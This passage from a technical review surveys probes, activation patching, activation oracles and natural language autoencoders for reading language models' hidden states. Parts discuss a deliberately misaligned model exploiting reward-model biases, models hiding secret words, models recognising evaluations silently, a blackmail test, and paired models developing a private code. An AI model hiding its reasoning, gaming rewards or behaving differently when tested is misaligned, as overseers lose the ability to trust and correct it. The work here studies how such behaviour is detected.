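The method starts with a linear classifier that predicts the property. The classifier's weights define one or more directions in the hidden state, and the method removes the part of the state that lies along them. For a single direction w of length one, the new state is

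h′ = h − (w · h)w

Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train another classifier on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat. They then run the rest of the model on the altered states. If the model does worse on its main task, it may have been using the property.

*Amnesic Probing* applies this test only where a probe succeeds, on the grounds that a model cannot use information that a probe can't recover better than chance. That assumption is doubtful when the probe is linear, because Huang and Chang's image model used counts that classifiers recovered poorly.

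Repeatedly removing a property from a hidden state also makes random changes to the state, so a drop in performance could come from those changes instead of the missing property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way.

### A calculation with known middle values

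Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, combined probes with several interventions on CODI. They trained a three-layer model with six latent tokens to apply the same rule repeatedly:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Here, mod 50 means taking the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the middle value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, and the remainder, 39, is the answer. This task is useful because every middle value is known and each step depends on the result of the one before.

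Liang and Pan trained a separate probe for each quantity, position and depth in the model. Each probe chooses among the numbers 0 to 49, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. For two-step problems like this one, the probes recovered the middle value almost perfectly at all six latent positions. They could already decode it at the start marker, after the second layer. The logit lens gave similar results, assigning the correct value an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the latent positions.

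Probes mostly failed to recover the last input, 4 in the example, from the latent tokens. They recovered it almost every time at the closing marker and about 85% of the time at the position where the model answers. Several attention heads at the answer position also attended strongly to the last input. The latent tokens therefore seem to carry the 22, while the 4 seems to reach the answer more directly.

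Liang and Pan do not report a control task, and their held-out test does not rule out memorisation. The middle value depends only on the first two inputs, which have 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible combinations. Each probe trains on up to about 3,200 examples, so many combinations in the test set probably also appeared in training, and a probe could improve its test score by memorising them. Holding out entire combinations would be a stricter test. However, the logit lens, which has no trained weights of its own, also finds the middle value, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

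### Which copies does the model use?

To test whether the model uses the middle value, Liang and Pan doubled one of the inputs and then patched in states from the original run. For example, changing the 3 to a 6 changes the middle value from 22 to 43 and the answer from 39 to 23. If patching in one state brings back 39, that state carries the information the model was missing.

Patching the start marker after the second layer restored the answer every time. Patching the first latent position restored it in about 80% of cases and patching the second in about 70%, but patching later ones never did. When the last input was changed instead, patching the latent tokens never helped, but patching the answer position after the second layer always worked, which confirms that the last input takes the direct route.

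These results alone suggest that the later latent tokens hold unused copies of the middle value, but another experiment complicates this. Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the two markers and all six latent tokens, and accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8% on problems the model had previously answered correctly. They then unblocked one position at a time.

| Position | Patching restores the answer | Accuracy when only this position is unblocked |
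|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100% | 4.9% |
| Latent 1 | about 80% | 87% |
| Latent 2 | about 70% | 97% |
| Latent 3 | 0% | 94% |
| Latent 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Latent 5 | 0% | 47% |
| Latent 6 | 0% | 28% |

Latents 3 and 4 can therefore supply the middle value almost by themselves, even though patching them has no effect. This is probably because the model keeps several copies of the value. After a patch at latent 3, the first two latent tokens still hold the wrong value, and the answer position can read it from there. The start marker shows the opposite pattern because the model computes the latent tokens from it. Patching the marker corrects all of them, but the answer position gets almost nothing from the marker directly. The blocking experiment shows what each latent token can supply when the others are unavailable, which may differ from what the model uses it for in a normal run.

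A more specific test copies a state from another problem into the original run. The other problem has inputs 5, 2 and 4, so its last input is the same as the original's, but its middle value is 11 and its answer is 45. If the model relies on the copied state for the middle value, its answer should change from 39 to 45. Across many such pairs, the model switched to the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases when the state was copied at the start marker, 80.1% at latent 1, 71.5% at latent 2, 0.5% at latent 5 and never at latent 6.

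These results are good evidence that the model uses the early latent tokens to carry the middle value. They don't show that the model reads the value the same way the probe does, because each patch replaces the entire state. Amnesic probing could test this more directly by removing only the directions the probe uses.

### Longer calculations

On three-step problems, both middle values are usually decodable, although in some training runs only the second is. With four or more steps, the earlier values are no longer reliably decodable. In a seven-step problem with middle values s₂ to s₇, only s₇ is reliably decodable, sometimes together with s₆. Liang and Pan found the same pattern with 31 steps, and it changed little when they varied the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 or the number of layers from two to seven.

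The probes were trained only on problems that the model answered correctly. This could bias the results for long problems, because the long problems it gets right may be those where early inputs matter least. But the logit lens readings, which average over all test problems, show the same loss of early values, so the choice of problems can't be the whole explanation.

The model might not need the early values because different values can lead to the same result. Suppose the next input is 10. A current value of 22 becomes 22 × 10 + 1 = 221, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. A current value of 7 becomes 71, which also leaves 21. All ten values ending in 2 or 7 give 21, so after this step it no longer matters which of them the model had.

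With a modulus of 41, the same step turns 22 into 16 and 7 into 30, and no two values give the same result. In general, multiplying by x merges values in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. A prime modulus shares no divisor above 1 with any smaller input, so nothing merges. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge values, and on average less than one step remains after the last merge. A rough summary of the earlier steps, together with the last few inputs, is therefore often enough to get the answer.

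This fits the accuracies that Liang and Pan measured across problems of up to 31 steps:

| Modulus | Answer only | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 5.3% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 46 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 49 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |

CODI mostly fails with prime moduli, and even the last intermediate value is no longer decodable from its latent tokens. But the difference between prime and composite moduli is gradual. CODI also does badly with 46 and 49, which aren't prime but merge relatively little. With 46, almost all merges combine just two values, and with 49, only 6 of the 48 possible inputs merge any values.

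To check whether the explanation applies beyond modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplication with eight fixed lookup tables. In problems with seven or nine steps, the last middle value was decodable only if some of the tables merged values. In problems with up to four steps, the middle values were decodable either way. But with a modulus of 41, the model failed to form a reliable middle value even in two-step problems, so something besides merging matters, probably the difficulty of each step.

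Training also affects what a probe can find. When Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns CODI's teacher and student tasks, the last intermediate values were still decodable. When they also removed the teacher task, with its written steps, those values were no longer decodable. Intermediate values can also be decodable in models without latent tokens. In a three-layer model trained only on final answers, each intermediate value was decodable at the next input, though a five-layer version showed little or no trace of them.

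### Predicting which states will help

A probe's labels can also come from an intervention. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with written chains of thought instead of latent tokens. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions with and without written reasoning, then patched hidden states from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the run without it. They labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct.

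Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen across 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen successful state higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A probe might do well here just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs, because patches from earlier positions succeed more often. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. These scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so the original probes must have used more than position. The same kind of control would suit latent tokens, which also have positions but no fixed vocabulary.

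The study also shows why a probe's weights are a poor guide to how the two groups of states differ. Suppose one number in the hidden state contains a useful signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the second a large negative weight, even though its average is the same in both groups. In the real models, the weights pointed in a very different direction from the one that separates successful from unsuccessful states. Their median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

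For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore took the average successful state, subtracted half the average unsuccessful one, and rotated the state in the immediate-answer run to point in the resulting direction. This raised accuracy from 46% to 85% on Llama and from 52% to 86% on Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% for written reasoning.

The labels behind these gains depend on the correct answer to the question being tested. The method selects states already known to produce that answer, so it doesn't offer a way to solve new questions. Averaging the directions across all the questions in a task gave no better accuracy than no intervention. Successful states have enough in common for a probe to recognise them, but those shared features don't provide a single direction that makes the model answer correctly.

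### Matching latent tokens to written steps

A linear probe can also predict a whole vector. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, used this to compare latent tokens with written reasoning in Coconut and CODI models. They took 1,000 problems from GSM8K and collected both the latent tokens and the final-layer hidden state at the end of each written step. For each step, they averaged a small group of latent tokens that roughly corresponded to it, giving a vector z, and trained a linear map f to bring z close to the written-step state c. The training loss was

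1 − cos(f(z), c)

where cos is cosine similarity. The map raised this similarity by 0.61 compared with leaving the latent tokens unchanged. In a separate test without a trained map, Chang and colleagues projected the averaged latent tokens onto the vocabulary, and the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They conclude that latent tokens are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

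The similarity score is weaker evidence than it seems. Chang and colleagues don't describe testing the map on problems outside its training set. Their larger models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a map between two such states has nearly 17 million weights, while 1,000 problems provide only a few thousand pairs of vectors. A map that large could closely match its training examples even with the written steps shuffled.

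Hidden states from different problems can also be very similar. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, the average successful states of two different questions in the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.83 on Llama and 0.90 on Qwen. A map could therefore score well by returning roughly the same vector for every problem. A better test would check whether the mapped latent tokens are closer to their own written step than to steps from other problems. The 38% token match beats random guessing, but always choosing the most common token would be a more informative baseline.

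Passing these tests would still not show that the model uses the information the map recovers. When Chang and colleagues removed all the latent tokens, only 10.7% of answers changed.

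## How can a language model put a hidden state into words?

If a hidden state takes the place of a word in a language model's input, the model can continue the text as though it had read that word. Researchers use this to get whole-sentence descriptions of hidden states, and call the model that writes them a verbaliser. Unlike a linear probe, a verbaliser can describe things that nobody labelled in advance. It can also do much more computation than a probe, so it has more scope to add things that the state doesn't contain. Almost all results so far come from ordinary text models. In the one known attempt to train a verbaliser on CODI's latent tokens, its answers were mostly wrong.

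### Readers without training

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe a general method that needs no training. They run a model on one prompt and save a hidden state h from a chosen layer and position. They then run the same model, or a different one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's hidden state with f(h). The function f can leave the vector unchanged or translate it into another model's coordinates. The run on the second prompt then continues from the replaced state. The method is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is designed to reveal what the saved state contains.

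The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. "The capital of X is", with a country's hidden state in place of X, tests whether the reader can produce the capital from that state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that elicits descriptions to follow the last token of "Alexander the Great" through a model's layers. The earliest descriptions were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and the ones after that were about Alexander the Great. Vocabulary projection mostly fails in such early layers. On 12 tasks about facts and common sense, the untrained reader did better than trained probes on six and about as well on five.

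A correct description may include information that the state didn't hold. If the state for France encodes only "France", the reader can add "Paris" from what it learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information. The method guarantees that the reader receives nothing from the original prompt except the patched state.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, worked on the same idea at the same time and proposed a way to separate the two sources. They put the hidden state into a request to summarise a message, and score each word tᵢ of the summary by how much the state raises its probability:

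P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", but the state encodes only the mountain. "Mount Everest" should then score highly. The rest should score low, because a model that has just written "Mount Everest" might continue that way regardless of the state.

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE with Llama-2-70B-Chat on short texts from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each text describes a series of actions, and the reader has to choose which of two conditions an object is in at the end. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time and did better with hidden states from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well. Guessing would be right about half the time, so an untrained reader recovers useful but limited information.

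### Training a reader to answer questions

A model that has never seen hidden states in its input may be bad at reading them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tunes a model to read them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each training example combines a hidden state, a question and an answer. The state comes from a model given a prompt meant to produce some attribute, and another language model writes the prompt, question and answer. For example, the prompt might tell an assistant to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone. Some of the states come from the conversation after the instruction, so the fine-tuned model has to detect the instruction's effect.

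Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle receives the number of the layer that the states come from, one placeholder per state, and a question in ordinary language. After the oracle's second layer, each state vᵢ is added to the placeholder's own state hᵢ:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula gives the added vector the same length as the placeholder's state, so the oracle can take input from different layers without separate calibration.

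The training data has about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind comes from the LatentQA dataset. The second consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, made from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives the states from a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after it. This task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples.

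Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on tasks unlike their training. One used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle was trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned the secret word in training. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best existing method. Simple prompting methods that don't examine the model's internals did better than the oracle on one of three secret-keeping tasks.

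A harder test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies of 100 people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to state a fact about them, such as their favourite food. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had designed this kind of test in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* to check whether verbalisers merely reconstruct the input text, and LatentQA readers had scored barely above chance. On three open models, activation oracles reached about 14%, up from about 5% without training. They reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

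More varied training data usually helped. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Adding a dataset also adds examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison with the total fixed at 400,000. Using token prediction for 60% of those examples still improved most scores, and training on the full million examples improved them further.

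### Better questions and more layers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) document that activation oracles often give vague or invented answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame part of this on LatentQA's questions. Many are about details of a complicated prompt, and the hidden states may not contain those details, so training on these questions could teach the oracle to guess.

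Their replacement starts from the target model's own written chain of thought. Another language model splits it in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's hidden states for that text. For Qwen3-8B, this change alone raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance level. Reading five neighbouring layers at once and training on text written by the target model gave smaller gains. With these changes and double the injection strength, the score reached 0.435.

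Giving the oracle more hidden states also helps. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's state and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens' states. Asking more than once helps too. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

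### Training on reconstruction

All these trained readers need examples for which someone, or the text itself, can supply the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two language models as a pair. The activation verbaliser (AV) receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

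L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z sampled from AV(h)

The formula works without anyone knowing what h means, but it also doesn't require z to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the text that produced the state. The two models' starting point is therefore important.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, called the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Without training, the verbaliser produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first give both models a warm start. They cut passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the hidden state at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from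 the summary. This teaches them a readable format, but also Claude's guesses about what a language model might represent.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for writing descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the state more accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A Kullback–Leibler penalty helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

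FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach 0.6 to 0.8. The unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance could include details that matter to the model's answer.

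A hidden state can also be reconstructed well from a poor description. Chalnev independently developed a similar pair, whose descriptions were specific enough to identify the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, and that linear probes still classified the same states better.

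Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### One hidden state from start to finish

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model had already chosen "rabbit" at the line break.

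The hidden state comes from the line break, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The vector is rescaled and inserted into a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short passages describing it. The verbaliser is given neither the couplet nor the model's continuation. Its description mentions playful verse about an animal and a carrot, and suggests several possible endings with the word "rabbit". It also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

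The reconstructor then takes only this description as input. It runs the text through its layers and applies an affine map to the state at the last position to produce the rebuilt vector. During training, the distance between this vector and the original state would determine the verbaliser's reward.

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions into vectors. Subtracting the original version's vector from the edited one gives a direction Δ, which they added to the model's state at the line break:

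h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the endings made little sense. Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

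The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions at the end of the formula to mention a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the resulting direction produced more odd answers than steering with a random one. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the original result does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

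Both experiments suggest that the edited parts of a description correspond to something the model uses. They don't provide this evidence for the rest of the description, including the white jacket.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. The question mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

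Descriptions from five such conversations, each with a different language, showed the same early focus on the language of the reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. This discovery supports the descriptions particularly well because it doesn't depend on the verbaliser.

In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. For each conversation, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and checked whether any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such references on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

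No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change its beliefs. Adding a vector associated with being tested to the hidden states made references to evaluation more common in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made them less common. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the measured rate of these references fell or stayed the same each time, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

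These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often the model thinks it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions indicated this belief less often than the model's own written statements did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often included none from the relevant passage.

### An auditing benchmark

In a separate test, an AI agent had to work out why a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned these habits from invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

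Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the model's pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found the explanation almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help further.

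The autoencoder's own training text did not include those documents, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, whose weights contained some knowledge of them. The descriptions may draw on that knowledge as well as on the hidden state. An activation oracle trained only on the original model doesn't have this advantage.

The choice of layer mattered too. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, often described individual habits but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

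### Extending the autoencoder

A state from one layer and one position can miss information that the model stores elsewhere. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbaliser states from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, along with a weighted average of states from earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, they also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Together, these changes improved results on most of their tests and made the descriptions more accurate about the text.

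Every test score rose over the first 100 steps of training on reconstruction. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming plausible methods for maths problems and at revealing when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace such information with details that are more useful for reconstructing the vector. The version with the best reconstruction may therefore not be the most useful for studying hidden reasoning.

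The verbaliser also requires a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for each state it reads. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the states over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal when a model was making up a result, since signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the word appeared mainly in descriptions of states at the start of the reply. Reusing an autoencoder can also save work. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder loses little reconstruction quality on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model.

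The table compares the basic form of each method.

| Method | Input | Supervision | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | A state and a prompt | Usually none | A continuation of the prompt | One extra run of a model per reading |
| LatentQA | States and a question | Answers written by a language model | An answer | Fine-tuning a reader |
| Activation oracles | One or more states and a question | LatentQA data, classification labels and nearby tokens | An answer | 10 H100 GPU-hours to train for Qwen3-8B |
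| Natural language autoencoders | One state | Claude's summaries, then reconstruction | A free description | 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs for Gemma-3-27B, after the warm start |

The two training figures are for models of different sizes, so they don't give an exact ratio. Training an activation oracle for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, took 90 hours on the newer H200 GPU.

### Attempts on latent tokens

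Bauer and colleagues expect activation oracles to be particularly valuable for latent reasoning models, but they did not test any such model. Cywinski and colleagues studied CODI without using a verbaliser. No one appears to have published a test of Patchscopes, SelfIE or a natural language autoencoder on the latent tokens of Coconut or CODI.

The only known attempt to train an oracle for this purpose is informal. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an oracle for a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B. The oracle was trained on three tasks: predicting how removing a latent step would affect the answer, predicting the final answer early, and recovering the question from the latent tokens and the answer. Its interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". For example, when asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle output "72", the final answer to the problem.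 The notes give no accuracy figures.

The likely cause, according to iter.ca, is that all three training tasks involved the final answer, so the oracle learned to predict it without learning what the individual steps do. The logit lens never showed the final answer in a similar CODI model, so the oracle could be recovering an answer that the lens misses, or finishing the calculation itself from the intermediate results.

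Better training data is hard to produce because nobody knows in advance what a latent token means. iter.ca proposes using reinforcement learning to find ordinary text that leaves the model in the same hidden state as the latent token. That is close to the autoencoder's objective, which doesn't need labels either. But its warm start would need to change, because it relies on summaries of the text before a hidden state, and for a latent token that text contains the question but none of the silent steps. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the target, so with a small model retrained on equations it could have the same difficulty as Concept Lens.

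## Do verbalisers report the hidden state or their own guess?

A verbaliser can describe a hidden state correctly without reporting anything the model worked out. Suppose a verbaliser describes a latent token from the crossword problem as "30 minutes of crosswords". The token may contain the 30, or it may contain only the "10 minutes" and "3 crosswords" from the question, and the verbaliser could have multiplied them itself. A verbaliser can also add facts from its own training, as in the France and Paris example.

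Experiments show that both kinds of guessing are common and that popular benchmarks for verbalisers can't detect either kind. But a few results are hard to explain as guesses.

### High scores without any hidden states

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They first checked whether a benchmark from earlier work on Patchscopes and LatentQA requires such information. Each item tests a fact, such as the currency of the United States. The target model reads a text about the country, and the verbaliser has to name the currency from the resulting hidden states. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no hidden states.

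| Average accuracy on six kinds of fact | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader, states from every position | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, state from the last position | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The text-only model matched or beat both verbalisers. Patchscopes did worst, even though a question counted as correct if inserting the hidden state at any one of many layers produced the right answer.

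The LatentQA reader could get the text only from the hidden states, but it could have achieved these scores even if the states conveyed nothing else. Li and colleagues confirmed that the states contain enough of the text for this. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's states, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. It also averaged 64%.

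### Facts that only one model has learned

A better test uses facts that the target has learned and the reader hasn't. Li and colleagues trained target models on invented biographies, which give each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In the original version, the attributes fit the person's name, so a reader could guess them. A second version shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third, the fantasy version, uses fictional names and attributes.

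When asked for the person's country, the LatentQA reader was right 72% of the time on the original biographies and 3% on the shuffled ones. On the shuffled biographies, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical versions better than the ones the target model had learned. Both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every attribute in the fantasy biographies, although the target model had learned the answers.

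These low scores could also mean that the states contained little of the information. When Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on a variant with at most ten possible values per attribute, it averaged only 25%.

Another experiment avoids this uncertainty by reversing the roles. The reader learned fantasy biographies and the target did not, so the target's states couldn't contain the answers. The LatentQA reader still averaged 27%. It averaged 24% in a similar experiment where both models had learned such biographies, so it did no better when the target's states could have helped. Guessing probably accounts for some of the 27%, since there were so few possible values.

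The target models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. The readers were trained less broadly than activation oracles, which later did somewhat better on such biographies.

### Text inversion

A verbaliser can also recover the words near a hidden state and rephrase them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Suppose the text mentions modular arithmetic just before the model becomes uncertain about its working, and an oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The answer may be correct, but anyone could have reached it by reading the text. Activation oracles are especially prone to this because the task in about 600,000 of their million training examples is to produce words near a given position.

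To rule out text inversion, an experiment needs identical text with different hidden states. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing essential information. For instance, one problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. They made the model continue both with the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it relied on the words. However, Jakkli and colleagues report no probe for this test, so the two sets of states may not have differed detectably.

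They also took cases where the oracle had correctly identified why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, and planted a different mistake earlier in the text while keeping the words at the tested position the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but all eight new answers repeated a keyword from just before that position.

The oracle did badly when the nearby words gave no clue. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems to answer immediately and asked the oracle which number would come next. It kept naming the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

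One of their results does suggest that the oracle can read more than text. When they added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's hidden states, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing.

### Why a false description can reconstruct a state

Anthropic counts a natural language autoencoder's description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the hidden state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this criterion tests only whether the description identifies the state. A description can identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does.

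The training loss, ‖h − AR(z)‖², measures how closely the reconstructor, AR, recovers the hidden state h from the verbaliser's description z. It doesn't measure whether the description is true, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could use a private code in which a false description still produces an accurate reconstruction.

Imagine an autoencoder that works well and writes true English sentences. Now change its verbaliser, AV, so that it writes "subtract" wherever it would have written "add", and the other way round. Change the reconstructor too, so that it reverses the swap before processing the text. For every hidden state, the new pair gives

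AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(AV(h))

The loss is therefore unchanged. But a model that is about to add 30 and 40 is now described as about to subtract them. Swapping every word this way could produce gibberish, such as Šekrst and Geld's example "bagh kel kel", which the reconstructor could learn to decode but no person could read.

The warm start and the Kullback–Leibler penalty discourage such codes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one in their paraphrasing tests. Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion about a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. When an outside model reworded a description without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have with a description of another conversation.

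A verbaliser can also give a false description without using a code. In the pens example, it might describe the latent token as "the number 24, which the model will add to 5". The words "the number 24" may be enough to identify the state, but the rest is false, because the model reached 29 by computing 30 − 1. The loss depends on how close the reconstructed vector is to the original, not on what the model does with the 24, so the false words raise it only if they move the vector further away.

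Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description produced a direction that changed how Claude ended its couplet, so the words in a description do matter. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence, which the reconstruction score alone could not have provided, came from changing the model's state and watching its output.

A similar doubt applies to signs that a model recognises tests. The measured rate of these signs changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic. But the rate would change in the same way if the hidden state represented only how artificial a prompt looked, without any belief about being tested.

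Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that these methods are often missing where people most want to use autoencoders, such as when searching for hidden goals. This objection is weaker for arithmetic in latent tokens, where researchers can replace a token and predict the new answer.

### How strongly reconstruction favours true claims

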